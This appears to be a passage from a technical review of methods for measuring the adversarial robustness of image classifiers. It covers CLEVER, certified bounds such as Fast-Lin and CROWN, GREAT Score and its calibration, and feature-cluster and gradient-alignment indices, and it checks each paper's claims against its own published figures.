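Weng and colleagues suggest that a large gap between the CLEVER score and the attack distance may mean that a better attack exists, and they treat the small gaps for Carlini-Wagner as a sign that the attack is near-optimal in ℓ2. A large gap is a good reason to try other attacks, but the gap alone doesn't establish either conclusion.

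A second-order CLEVER score does not reliably confirm the first-order score. Weng and colleagues found that the averages of the two scores on the tanh network are usually close, and they concluded that the scores agree, but the scores differed much more on individual images. Against the runner-up class, the second-order score was 58% higher on average on images where it was the larger, and the first-order score was 77% higher on average on the rest. Against a random class, the figures were 68% and 55%.

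These scores used 100 batches of 200 samples, about a twenty-fifth as many samples as the original experiments. Weng and colleagues give only average attack distances for this network, which would hide errors like those on Inception-v3.

### Lower bounds from verification

Exact solvers for neural-network verification, such as MIPVerify, are slow. Reluplex, one of the first, could take several hours for a network with 300 hidden units and only five inputs. Faster methods give only a certified lower bound.

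*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* introduced one called Fast-Lin, alongside Fast-Lip. Fast-Lin doesn't use the gradient. It replaces the network with a simpler function that never exceeds the margin:

1. Choose a size ε. Working forwards through the layers, compute an interval from l to u that contains each unit's input for every change of size up to ε.
2. If l is at least 0, the ReLU passes its input on unchanged. If u is at most 0, it outputs zero. If l is negative and u is positive, enclose the ReLU between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l). The lower line passes through the origin, and the upper one meets the ReLU at both ends of the interval.
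3. Working backwards from the margin, use the upper line for each unit that lowers the margin and the lower line for each unit that raises it. The result is a linear function of the input that is never above the true margin.
4. Find the smallest value of this linear function in the ball. By Hölder's inequality, this is its value at the original input minus ε times the q-norm of its coefficients. If the result is positive, no change of size up to ε can alter the prediction.
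5. Repeat with larger or smaller ε to find the largest value that passes.

For the earlier one-dimensional margin g(x) = 3 − max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1), with the input at 0, the boundary is at 5/3 and the first-order bound is 1. Both ReLU units lower the margin, so Fast-Lin uses their upper linear bounds. These bounds equal the ReLUs at x = ε, so the method returns 5/3, the true distance.

Fast-Lin loses accuracy when some units raise the margin and others lower it. For g(x) = 3 − 2·max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1), the boundary is at x = 2, but Fast-Lin gives a bound of about 1.55. Its lower line for the second unit falls below the ReLU, so the calculation underestimates how much that unit raises the margin.

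Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, generalised the method as CROWN, in which the two lines need not be parallel. For a ReLU whose state is uncertain, the lower line has slope 1 if u is at least as large as |l|, and slope 0 otherwise. This minimises the area between the line and the ReLU, but does not necessarily maximise the final bound. In the last example, CROWN gives 1.5, slightly worse than Fast-Lin, but on the larger trained networks in the paper it raised the average certified bound by 19% to 26%.

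CROWN also computes bounds for networks with smooth units such as tanh and sigmoid, using tangents and chords as the enclosing lines. On three-layer MNIST networks with 1,024 units per layer, the average ℓ2 bound was 0.508 for ReLU, 0.445 for sigmoid and 0.273 for tanh. The enclosing lines may fit sigmoid and tanh less closely than ReLU, so these differences don't prove that the ReLU network is the most robust.

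### CLEVER beside exact and certified values

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* compares all these measures. The table gives average ℓ∞ distances for fully connected MNIST networks, on 100 images with random target classes. The attack distances come from the Carlini-Wagner attack and the exact distances from Reluplex, which was feasible only for the two smallest networks.

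| Layers × units per layer | Fast-Lip (certified) | Fast-Lin (certified) | CLEVER | Exact | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 20 | 0.0270 | 0.0309 | 0.0428 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 |
| 3 × 20 | 0.0142 | 0.0229 | 0.0385 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 |
| 2 × 1,024 | 0.0251 | 0.0308 | 0.0708 | – | 0.1291 |
| 3 × 1,024 | 0.0124 | 0.0222 | 0.0717 | – | 0.1484 |
| 4 × 1,024 | 0.0026 | 0.0082 | 0.0793 | – | 0.1303 |

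On the two small networks, the attack overshot the exact distance by 4% and 19%, while the CLEVER score was about 45% too low. Most of the gap between score and attack therefore arose because the score was too low. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* describes CLEVER as close to the true minimum, which is generous for a score only slightly more than half of it. The average scores err on the safe side here, but individual scores could still be too high.

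LP-Full, a slower certified method that solves a linear programme for every unit instead of using fixed lines, can even do better than CLEVER on networks this small. On the 2 × 20 network in ℓ2, its average certified bound was 0.918, the average CLEVER score was 0.843, and the attack distance was 1.196. The certified bound was therefore closer to Δmin on average, and it is also more reliable because it is proven.

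The certified bounds become much looser on large networks. From two layers to four, Fast-Lin's average fell by almost three-quarters, while the attack distance hardly changed. The most likely explanation is that errors in the enclosing lines build up from layer to layer. Zhang and colleagues used the same images and targets for the four-layer network, and CROWN raised the certified average to 0.0100. The average Δmin is therefore between 0.0100 and 0.1303, a thirteenfold range. CLEVER's 0.0793 is inside that range, but the data don't show whether it is too high or too low.

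Fast-Lip's bounds loosen the most as networks get deeper. To bound L, it finds the largest possible value of each gradient entry separately, switching the uncertain ReLUs on or off to maximize that entry. It then takes the norm of these maxima, although no single input may produce them all. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the average ℓ2 bound was 0.004 for Fast-Lip, 0.059 for Fast-Lin and 0.075 for CROWN.

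These methods were fast for their time. Fast-Lin took 0.16 seconds per image on the 2 × 1,024 network, and CROWN took about a minute on networks with more than 10,000 units, both on a single processor core. But in 2018 the certified methods had been tested only on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and CLEVER's main advantage was that it could run on ImageNet classifiers. Certified methods have since been applied to networks of that size too, including AlexNet and VGG-16 with the 2021 layer-by-layer bounds.

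### The 2024 adversarial-distance study

Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, tried to bound Δmin from above with an attack distance and from below with CLEVER, which they call a certification method. CLEVER only estimates a lower bound, so only the upper bound is guaranteed, as they acknowledge.

The study's main attack takes one small PGD step at a time and stops as soon as the label changes. The second attack depends on the norm: HopSkipJump for ℓ∞, Carlini-Wagner for ℓ2, and EAD, which penalises both ℓ1 and ℓ2 size, for ℓ1. Each image's attack distance is the smaller of the two results. The largest of these distances over all the images becomes CLEVER's sampling radius R, so the CLEVER scores in this study aren't independent of attacks.

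The table covers three CIFAR-10 networks tested on 500 images. The first had standard training, the second also trained on randomly altered and noisy images, and the third had adversarial training. The last column gives the share of images whose CLEVER score was above the attack distance.

| Training | Norm | Average attack distance | Average CLEVER score | Score too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ℓ2 | 0.146 | 0.090 | 15% |
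| Standard | ℓ∞ | 0.0052 | 0.0042 | about 15% |
| Random noise | ℓ2 | 0.305 | 0.161 | 17% |
| Random noise | ℓ∞ | 0.0102 | 0.0128 | 54% |
| Adversarial | ℓ2 | 1.778 | 0.402 | 14% |

For the noise-trained network in ℓ∞, more than half of the scores were demonstrably wrong. Siedel and colleagues suspect that training with random noise distorted the CLEVER scores, because CLEVER also samples at random. The training may have flattened the margin at typical random points while leaving it steep in the directions that attacks find. This would also explain why the scores overstated the benefit of the training. The noise-trained network's ℓ∞ score was three times the standard network's, but its attack distance was only twice the standard network's.

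More sampling produced fewer overestimates but took much longer. With 5 batches of 5 samples, 37% of the standard network's ℓ2 scores were too high, and 500 images took 15 minutes. With the original setting of 500 batches of 1,024, the share fell to 15% and the run took 18.5 hours. A tenth of that time was enough to reduce the share to 20%.

In ℓ1, CLEVER was far too low for the standard network. The average score was 0.18, against an attack distance of 3.66, and many images scored zero, which is always a valid lower bound but gives no information. Since CLEVER can be far too low in one norm and too high in another on the same network, multiplying every score by a fixed factor wouldn't correct it.

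Siedel and colleagues suggest setting R to each image's own attack distance, so that CLEVER doesn't waste samples on points further away. This might well improve the estimate of L. But CLEVER caps every score at R, so no score could then exceed the attack distance. The share of detectable errors would fall to zero even if the estimates of L were no better, and evaluators would need exact distances to find the remaining errors.

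The attack distances were more useful. At the usual ℓ∞ test size of 8/255, robust accuracy was 0% for the standard network and 1.4% for the noise-trained network, which makes them look almost equally weak. But on average, the noise-trained network withstood the attacks up to about twice the distance.

The adversarially trained network's average attack distance of 1.778 is not a guaranteed upper bound on its average Δmin. The attacks failed on 4% of its images, and Siedel and colleagues gave those images the largest distance found on any other image. The true Δmin for those images could be larger.

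## Scores for whole models from generated images

An average over a test set depends on which images are in the set. In *GREAT Score*, Li, Chen and Ho (2023) ranked ImageNet models with AutoAttack on 100 random selections of 10,000 test images. The average rank correlation with the ranking from all 50,000 images was 0.907, where 1 would mean the same order every time. They therefore proposed measuring "global" robustness, the average Δmin over every image that the data source could produce, counting misclassified images as zero.

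Nobody can draw unlimited images from the true data distribution, so Li and colleagues use a generative model, a network that turns a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into a realistic image of a requested class.

### From margins to a score

The GREAT Score takes four steps:

1. Pick a class y at random, draw a latent code z from the standard normal distribution, and generate an image x = G(z|y).
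2. Run the classifier on x and convert its logits to numbers f₁(x), …, f_K(x) between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues use a sigmoid on each logit for CIFAR-10 and softmax for ImageNet.
3. Compute the local score g(x) = √(π/2) · max( f_y(x) − max_{k≠y} f_k(x), 0 ).
4. Repeat for many images and average the local scores.

The constant √(π/2) is about 1.253. If the classifier gives the right class 0.7 and the next-highest class 0.2, the local score is 0.5 × 1.253 ≈ 0.63. A misclassified image scores 0, and no image can score more than 1.253. The method requires the classifier's output scores but not its gradients, and only one forward pass per image.

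According to the paper's main theorem, the expected score is a certified lower bound, in ℓ2, on the average Δmin over the generator's images. Li and colleagues also claim that each local score is a certified lower bound on Δmin for its image.

A second theorem covers sampling error. The average of n local scores is within t of the expected score, with probability at least 1 − α, if

n ≥ 32e · ln(2/α) / t².

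For t = 0.05 and α = 0.05, the formula requires about 128,000 images. Li and colleagues use 500, for which it guarantees only t = 0.80 on a scale that ends at 1.253. But the formula is very loose. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result for averages of bounded quantities, gives t of about 0.076 for 500 images, so sampling error isn't the main concern.

### What the proof covers

The proof relies on a lemma about averaging over random noise. Let h be any function with values between 0 and 1, and let H(x) be the average of h(x + z) over standard normal z. Even if h is discontinuous, H changes by at most √(2/π) ≈ 0.798 per unit of distance. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) proves this by showing that the slope of H in any direction is at most the average absolute value of a standard normal variable, which is √(2/π). Dividing a margin by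 this limit multiplies it by √(π/2), the constant in the local score.

Li and colleagues apply the lemma to the margin as a function of the latent code, so it bounds how fast the average margin can change when every latent code shifts by the same vector. But the next line of the proof adds the change δ to the generated image instead. The lemma doesn't cover this, because changing an image's pixels by δ is different from shifting its latent code.

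The proof has two more gaps. It applies the same δ to every image, but an attacker can choose a different one for each. It also shows only that the average margin stays above zero when negative margins are counted as zero. This would be true even if the model still classified just one image in 500 correctly.

The argument does prove that the average margin, counted this way, stays positive if every latent code shifts by the same vector and the shift is shorter than the expected score. This guarantee applies to a smoothed average in the generator's latent space and gives no bound on Δmin for the classifier.

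The lemma has a sound use in randomised smoothing, where the deployed classifier itself adds noise to its input many times and averages the outputs. The resulting certificate is a distance in pixel space, but it holds only for the smoothed classifier. As *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* notes, the lemma gives a radius of at most ½√(π/2) ≈ 0.63 for standard normal noise, half the maximum local score.

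### Rescaling the logits

The ellipse model is a counterexample to the theorem, so the problem is not only in the proof. At the origin, the logits of A and B are 1 and 0, and Δmin is 1. The table shows the local score at the origin, computed with softmax, after several changes to the model.

| Version of the ellipse model | Δmin | Probability margin | Local score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
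| Logits divided by 10 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Logits multiplied by 10 | 1 | 0.9999 | 1.25 |
| Ellipse shrunk to a tenth of its size | 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.58 |

Multiplying the logits by 10 doesn't move the decision boundary, but it raises the score from 0.58 to 1.25, which is above Δmin. CLEVER doesn't have this problem when computed from logits.

In the last row, the boundary is ten times closer but the score is the same. The formula uses only the output at a single point, which doesn't show how far away the boundary is. If we move this small ellipse to the centre of the unit square and use a generator that returns only that central point, we meet all the theorem's conditions, but the theorem's "lower bound" is almost six times the true distance.

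Another weakness of the sigmoid that Li and colleagues use for CIFAR-10 is that adding the same number to every logit changes the margin between the sigmoid outputs, even though it leaves the softmax output unchanged. For logits of 1 and 0, adding 10 to both reduces the margin from 0.23 to about 0.00003.

### Generated and real images

Even a correct bound for generated images wouldn't automatically apply to real ones. Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2022) proved in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* that a classifier's average robustness on the two can differ by at most the conditional Wasserstein distance between them. This is roughly the average distance one would have to move the generated images of each class to turn them into the real ones. The limit holds because moving an image by 0.1 can't change its distance to the nearest misclassified point by more than 0.1.

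This limit is useful only if the generator is extremely accurate. A mismatch of 0.02 (about five brightness levels) in each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 entries amounts to an ℓ2 distance of 1.1, which is about as large as the average attack distance for the weaker models that Li and colleagues tested.

The generated images were easier than real ones. All 17 CIFAR-10 models were more accurate under AutoAttack on images from the generator StyleGAN2 than on the real test set, by 5 to 14 percentage points. The average GREAT Score was about 14% lower on 500 real test images than on the generated ones.

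Generated test images may also favour models trained on generated images. The four models with the highest AutoAttack accuracy on StyleGAN2's images had all been trained with generated images. One of them, a small network by Sehwag and colleagues, ranked eleventh of the 17 on real images and fourth on generated ones.

### Agreement with RobustBench

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack at a fixed perturbation size. Li and colleagues compared the GREAT Score with RobustBench's rankings for the 17 CIFAR-10 models, using an ℓ2 size of 0.5, and for five ImageNet models. RobustBench is a convenient reference, but its accuracy figures come from attacks and its rankings depend on the perturbation size. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack's rankings at sizes 0.3 and 0.7 had a correlation of 0.9485.

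Li and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.6618 between the uncalibrated score and RobustBench on CIFAR-10. Their published scores on real test images reproduce this figure, but the scores on generated images give about 0.62.

The table shows six of the models under their RobustBench labels, slightly shortened. The last three columns use generated images.

| Model | RobustBench accuracy | Average Carlini-Wagner distance | GREAT Score | Calibrated GREAT Score |
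|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi_extra | 82.3% | 1.859 | 0.507 | 1.216 |
| Augustin_WRN | 76.3% | 1.332 | 0.583 | 1.206 |
| Gowal | 74.5% | 1.253 | 0.124 | 1.116 |
| Wu2020 | 73.7% | 1.369 | 0.128 | 1.110 |
| Augustin2020 | 72.9% | 1.285 | 0.569 | 1.199 |
| Ding2020 | 66.1% | 1.095 | 0.112 | 0.909 |

Augustin2020's uncalibrated score is more than four times Wu2020's, although its attack distance is 6% smaller and its RobustBench accuracy is slightly lower. Differences in output confidence between the two models would produce this pattern.

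On ImageNet, the correlation was 0.8 (a caption in the paper gives 0.9, but that doesn't match the scores). With only five models, a random order would correlate at least this well about 7% of the time. RobustBench had no ℓ2 ranking for ImageNet, so Li and colleagues compared their ℓ2 score with an ℓ∞ ranking.

### Calibration brings attacks back

To reduce the effect of output scaling, Li and colleagues calibrate the score with a temperature, a number that divides the inputs to a softmax or sigmoid. A low temperature makes the outputs more extreme. They run the Carlini-Wagner attack on every generated image for every model, then search temperatures from 0 to 2 for the one that brings the ranking of models by GREAT Score closest to their ranking by attack distance.

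They tried this with four output layers. The correlations with RobustBench on CIFAR-10 were:

- softmax: −0.50
- sigmoid: 0.71
- softmax followed by sigmoid: −0.25
- sigmoid followed by softmax: 0.90.

With plain softmax, more robust models tended to score lower, even after calibration. Li and colleagues chose the last option because it gave the best result, and it also raised the correlation with AutoAttack accuracy on the generated images from 0.37 to 0.69.

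The 0.90 correlation is probably inflated. Li and colleagues chose both the temperature and the output layer using the same 17 models on which they report it, so it doesn't show how well the calibrated score would rank new models. One shared temperature also can't correct for differences between models, so multiplying one model's logits by 10 still changes its score relative to the others.

The calibrated score is no longer attack-independent, because its temperature comes from attacks. Calibration needs a group of models, a common set of images and an attack distance for each image on each model, and the Carlini-Wagner attack needs gradients. Once the temperature is fixed, an evaluator can score another model without attacking it.

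Calibration also makes it false that each local score is a lower bound on Δmin. For Rebuffi_extra, AutoAttack left 87.2% of the generated images correctly classified at size 0.5, so Δmin is at most 0.5 for the other 12.8%. If no local score exceeded Δmin, the average could be at most 0.128 × 0.5 + 0.872 × 1.253 ≈ 1.157. The reported average is 1.216, so some local scores must exceed Δmin. The same calculation shows that the claim is false for ten of the 17 models.

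With a sigmoid followed by softmax and ten classes, an average score of 1.216, close to the maximum of 1.253, is possible only if the calibration temperature is below about 0.17. As the temperature approaches zero, the score of every correctly classified image approaches 1.253, while misclassified images score 0. The GREAT Score therefore approaches 1.253 times the model's ordinary accuracy on generated images. Differences in ordinary accuracy may thus explain much of the agreement between the calibrated ranking and RobustBench.

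### Speed and black-box services

The GREAT Score's clearest advantage is speed. For Rebuffi_extra, it took 0.038 seconds per image, compared with 61 seconds for AutoAttack. For 500 images, that is about 19 seconds compared with eight and a half hours. Li and colleagues describe the speed-up as 800 to 2,000 times, but their published times give about 450 to 1,800 times. Calibration takes extra time because it runs 200 iterations of the Carlini-Wagner attack for every image and model.

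Because the method needs only output scores, Li and colleagues could also apply it to six online services that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They generated 500 faces for each of four groups and took the true labels from another classifier. All six services scored lower on faces with glasses than on faces without. BetaFace, for example, scored 0.547 with glasses and 0.973 without.

Comparing groups within one service is safer than comparing services, because the same output scaling applies to both groups. Baidu's overall score of 1.048 and Inferdo's 0.580 may differ only because Baidu's outputs are more confident. Li and colleagues checked the group difference on one service, DeepFace, using the Square attack with 100 queries and an ℓ2 perturbation size of 2. Accuracy under attack was 65.8% for faces with glasses and 89.0% for faces without. The score and accuracy under attack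 both count misclassified images against the model, so their agreement could partly reflect ordinary mistakes on faces with glasses.

Li, Chen and Ho, in *GRE Score*, have since extended the approach to language models, using generated text and a margin between refusal scores.

### Splitting the score by class

A single average can hide large differences between classes. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, April 2026) proposes grouping the images by true class and averaging the local scores within each group. The average of these class scores, weighted by the number of images in each class, equals the original score. The paper presents the class scores as certified, but that claim depends on the false theorem.

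They summarise the differences between classes in four ways:

- the Robustness Disparity Index, which is the highest class score minus the lowest
- a Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality, which is 0 when all classes score the same
- the lowest class score
- the average class score minus half the disparity index, as a penalised overall score.

Like Li and colleagues, Shah and colleagues tested 17 models for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. They mention both test sets and generated images, but their CIFAR-10 scores are within 0.01 of those Li and colleagues obtained on real test images, so Shah and colleagues probably used real images too.

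Shah and colleagues calibrate the scores without running attacks. They choose the temperature at which the scores best match the models' ranking by accuracy on unaltered images, assuming that more robust models are also more accurate. They acknowledge that this assumption may not hold across different kinds of model, and their introduction describes a tension between robustness and accuracy. The standard ResNet-18 in PRBench is a counterexample, since it was the most accurate of its group on unaltered images but failed completely under AutoAttack.

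Shah and colleagues report that calibration raised the rank correlation with RobustBench from 0.662 to 0.871 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.9 to 1 on ImageNet. The published scores match the ImageNet figures, but the calibrated CIFAR-10 scores give a correlation of only about 0.52, so by the published scores, calibration made the CIFAR-10 ranking worse.

The differences between classes are more convincing. Cats had the lowest score in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models and dogs in the other four, while cars had the highest in ten. For Augustin2020, the class scores ranged from 0.218 for cats to 0.652 for cars. All the classes share a model's output scaling, so scaling alone is unlikely to explain the gap. However, a low score for cats may only mean that the model often misclassifies them. In 2021, Benz and colleagues attacked models and found that robust accuracy can differ by more than 30 percentage points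 between classes.

The ImageNet class scores are much less certain. Two models scored 0.000 on one class, velvet (a caption in the paper calls it viaduct), meaning they misclassified nearly all its images or got them right only by tiny margins. But ImageNet's test set has only 50 images per class, and by Shah and colleagues' error formula, each class score could be off by about 0.41 when all 1,000 classes are scored at once.

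Shah and colleagues also conclude that more robust models treat classes less equally, but this depends on the measure of inequality. Across the CIFAR-10 models, the overall score has a rank correlation of about 0.90 with the disparity index and about −0.81 with the Gini coefficient. Doubling every class score doubles the disparity index but doesn't change the Gini coefficient. Wu2020 has the smallest disparity index (0.111), and Shah and colleagues call it the fairest model. Augustin2020 has the largest (0.435), but its lowest class score is higher than Wu2020's highest, and its Gini coefficient is lower (0.142 against 0.194).

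## Scores from feature clusters and gradient patterns

An index can rank models without estimating Δmin. ROBY and the Robustness Difference Index (RDI) measure how tightly a network clusters its inputs in one of its last layers. Structural gradient alignment (SGA) measures how well the edges in an image line up with patterns in the network's gradient. All three are much faster than a strong attack and need no adversarial examples. But their scores aren't distances, and no theorem connects them to Δmin, so they have to be justified by how well they agree with attacks.

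### Distances between features

Near its output, a neural network turns each input into a list of numbers called a feature vector, from which it computes the class scores. *ROBY* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) argues that tight, widely separated clusters of feature vectors leave more room between the inputs and the decision boundary. *RDI* (Song, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) bases its index on the same idea.

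For each class k, let c_k be the average feature vector and a_k the average distance of the class's vectors from c_k. ROBY computes a value for every pair of classes:

r_ij = a_i + a_j − ‖c_i − c_j‖.

It rescales these values so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1, then averages them. A lower score is meant to indicate a more robust model. (One of the printed equations replaces a_k with 1 minus a rescaled distance, which would make tight clusters look bad. The paper's algorithm uses the distance itself.)

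RDI compares two averages. IntraD is the average of a_k over the classes, and InterD is the average distance of the class centres from their common mean. Then

RDI = (InterD − IntraD) / max(InterD, IntraD).

The result lies between −1 and 1, and higher is better.

Suppose a network has a single feature and three classes, with centres at 0, 4 and 10. Each class has two inputs, one 0.5 below its centre and one 0.5 above. The pair values are −3, −5 and −9, which rescale to 1, 0.67 and 0, so ROBY is 0.56. InterD is 3.56 and IntraD is 0.5, so RDI is 0.86. If the inputs move to 1.5 either side of their centres, the gap between the two nearest classes shrinks from 3 to 1. RDI falls to 0.58, but ROBY stays at 0.56 because the pair values all rise by 2 and the rescaling cancels the change. Song and colleagues object more broadly that ROBY scores aren't comparable between models, because ROBY rescales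 within each model.

RDI groups inputs by predicted class, so it needs neither true labels nor gradients. It does need ordinary test inputs and access to the feature vectors. Song and colleagues say these vectors come from the second-to-last layer, but also that they have one entry per class, which fits the logits instead. Multiplying all the features by 10 doesn't change RDI, so it avoids the GREAT Score's scaling problem.

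### How the two indices performed

Chen and colleagues tested ROBY on ten undefended networks for each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10. The Pearson correlation between ROBY and PGD's success rate was between 0.89 and 0.98 when both used the same norm. The published scores also rank the ten networks in the same order as PGD on every dataset, in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. ROBY took about 0.2 seconds per network, compared with 16 to 31 seconds for PGD.

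Song and colleagues then tested both indices on newly trained networks. For images, they averaged the results of PGD, Carlini-Wagner, Square and R-FGSM (a gradient attack with a random first step), and for speech they used SirenAttack. The table gives rank correlations between each index and accuracy under attack, calculated from their published figures. The sign for ROBY is reversed so that 1 always means perfect agreement.

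| Dataset | Networks | RDI | ROBY | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.71 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 1.00 | −0.20 | −0.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 1.00 | −0.09 | −0.26 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 7 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Speech Commands | 5 | 1.00 | −0.60 | −0.40 |

In its own paper, ROBY ranked models in the same order as the attacks did. It didn't when other researchers tested it, although they were proposing a rival index, RDI, which did match the attack order in their paper. The attack results also differed between the two papers. Of the five architectures that appear in both, AlexNet was the least robust on CIFAR-10 in the ROBY paper and the most robust in the RDI paper.

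RDI also ranks the networks correctly on all six datasets, and on four of them it provides information that ordinary accuracy doesn't. On CIFAR-100, ordinary accuracy gives the same ranking, and on Tiny-ImageNet it swaps only two networks.

The attacks behind these rankings were weak. On CIFAR-10 the perturbation limit was 0.1, but PGD took ten steps of 0.0025, so it could move a pixel by at most 0.025 from its starting value. A strong attack at 0.1 would probably have fooled every undefended network on nearly every image, leaving their scores too similar to rank. On MNIST, an undefended ResNet101 classified 49% of images correctly under PGD at size 0.3, while the undefended MNIST network in Chen, Wu and colleagues' pixel-rounding experiments scored 0% at that size. Gradient masking alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the gradient-free Square attack had about the same success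 rate as PGD.

RDI took 4.4 seconds per network on average, about a thirtieth of the time PGD took. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes and so 19,900 pairs of classes, ROBY took 220 seconds and RDI took 9.

Both papers also compared undefended networks with adversarially trained versions. RDI rose in almost every case, and ROBY improved in 29 of 30. But ROBY gave the undefended CIFAR-10 ResNet101 a better (lower) score, 0.209, than nine of the ten adversarially trained networks, which scored as high as 0.600. Chen and colleagues don't report attack results for the adversarially trained networks, so readers can't check this ranking directly. It is hard to believe, though, because adversarial training usually affects robustness far more than the choice of architecture does.

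*Estimating the Robustness of Classification Models* (2021) tested a different cluster score on 12 ImageNet models, with more modest results. At medium perturbation sizes, the score explained 66% of the variance in accuracy under DeepFool and 44% under the single-step fast gradient sign method. The relationship was weaker for very small perturbations, which hardly affected any model, and for very large ones, which caused every model to fail.

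### Tight clusters can lie close to the boundary

Distances between features alone don't show how far an input has to move to change the prediction, because that also depends on how much the network stretches a change in the input before the feature layer. ROBY and RDI don't account for this stretching.

The line-image classifier of Fawzi and colleagues gets the highest possible RDI, 1, even though a shift of 0.01 per pixel brings any image to the decision boundary. Its only feature is the sum of the pixels, which is the same for every image in a class and differs between the two classes. IntraD is therefore 0, which makes RDI 1.

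Trained networks can behave in a similar way. In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied networks trained long after they had stopped making errors on the training data. The features of each class then shrink towards a single point and the class centres spread out as evenly as possible, which is called neural collapse. PGD could reduce the accuracy of these networks to 0%, although Papyan and colleagues, who described neural collapse in 2020, had claimed that it makes networks more robust. Targeted attacks moved an image's features almost exactly to the centre of the target class. Adversarially trained networks also formed clusters, but with more variation within each class.

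This conflicts with Song and colleagues' explanation for RDI's success, that adversarial training makes each class more compact. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Su and colleagues trained for longer, looked mainly at training images and didn't compute RDI. Still, an undefended network trained for longer could plausibly get a higher RDI than a robust one.

### Edges in the image and in the gradient

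SGA is based on the observation that the gradients of robust networks often look like the object in the image, while those of fragile networks look like noise. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) turned this into a score that needs only a few images, called probes. These can be unlabelled public pictures unrelated to the model's task. The main tests used ten probes per model, either celebrity portraits from CelebA-HQ or scenes from Places365.

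For each probe, the method works as follows:

1. Run the model and treat its own prediction as the correct answer.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This takes one backward pass.
3. Replace each gradient entry with its sign, or with zero if a filter removes it, and merge the colour channels into one grey image.
4. Convert the probe to grey as well, and smooth both images in the same way.
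5. Mark the pixels where brightness changes most sharply, such as the top 5%. This gives one edge map for the probe and one for the gradient.
6. Compare the maps, using either the Dice coefficient, a similarity measure called SSIM that works on small windows, or the average of the two.

The model's score is the average over its probes. The Dice coefficient of two maps A and B is 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|). If each map has 100 marked pixels and the maps share 30 of them, the coefficient is 60/200 = 0.3.

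The method needs gradients but no perturbation size or norm. It also works for models that answer questions about images in free text. These models have no fixed classes, so they don't have the margin that CLEVER requires.

To test whether the location of the edges matters, Wang and colleagues shuffled the pixels of each gradient. Agreement with PGD's rankings fell from 84% of model pairs to 62% on average, so location matters, but it doesn't explain all of the agreement. On one group of 13 classifiers, with CelebA-HQ probes, SGA's rankings still matched PGD's on 89% of pairs after shuffling, slightly more than CLEVER's did with intact gradients.

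An orderly gradient doesn't necessarily mean a robust network. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, measured how much the gradient's direction changed between successive PGD steps on small Fashion-MNIST networks, and found similar patterns in adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracy. SGA measures a different property.

### Choosing among 4,608 settings

The filter, the smoothing, the edge threshold and the comparison measure can be combined in 4,608 ways. Wang and colleagues describe four protocols for choosing a combination:

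- Uncalibrated: use the settings that spread the models' scores out the most. This needs no information about robustness, but adding a model to the group can change everyone's score.
- Transfer: choose the settings that best reproduce a known ranking of other models, then freeze them. A new model can then be scored on its own.
- Calibrated: choose the settings that best reproduce the known ranking of some models in the same group, called anchors, then score the rest.
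- Oracle: choose the settings that best reproduce the ranking of the very models under test. This only shows the best result the candidates allow and isn't usable in practice.

They tested SGA on four groups of models. Two were image classifiers, one was vision-language models (VLMs), which classify images by matching them with text, and one was large vision-language models (LVLMs), which answer questions about images. The reference ranking came from 50-step PGD with one start, using size 2 for the ℓ2 group and 8/255 for the others. The table shows the percentage of model pairs that each method ranked in the same order as PGD, averaged over the two public probe sets. Random guessing would score 50%.

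| Group | Models | Uncalibrated | Transfer | Calibrated | Oracle | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers, ℓ2 | 13 | 96.4 | 95.1 | 97.2 | 99.9 | 88.2 |
| Classifiers, ℓ∞ | 14 | 87.0 | 80.2 | 86.8 | 96.3 | 82.3 |
| VLMs, ℓ∞ | 7 | 78.5 | 78.4 | 80.6 | 95.6 | 73.3 |
| LVLMs, ℓ∞ | 5 | 73.1 | 80.2 | 76.9 | 99.5 | 43.0 |

Uncalibrated SGA beat CLEVER in all four groups, but CLEVER ran with 500 gradient samples instead of the original 512,000, and on images unrelated to the task. Even so, CLEVER did slightly better than transfer SGA on the ℓ∞ classifiers. For LVLMs, Wang and colleagues had to invent a substitute for CLEVER's margin, so its 43% is weak evidence about CLEVER itself.

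The calibrated results depend on a lot of prior knowledge. In the main tests, every model except one was an anchor, so the method only had to place one model in an otherwise known ranking.

Wang and colleagues take the oracle results as a sign that SGA can closely match attack-based rankings with the right settings. However, five models have only 120 possible orders, so a search over 4,608 settings could find a match by luck. If each setting produced an unrelated random order, about 38 would match the reference perfectly. The real settings give related orders, so there are fewer independent attempts, but the oracle's 99.5% for LVLMs is still very weak evidence.

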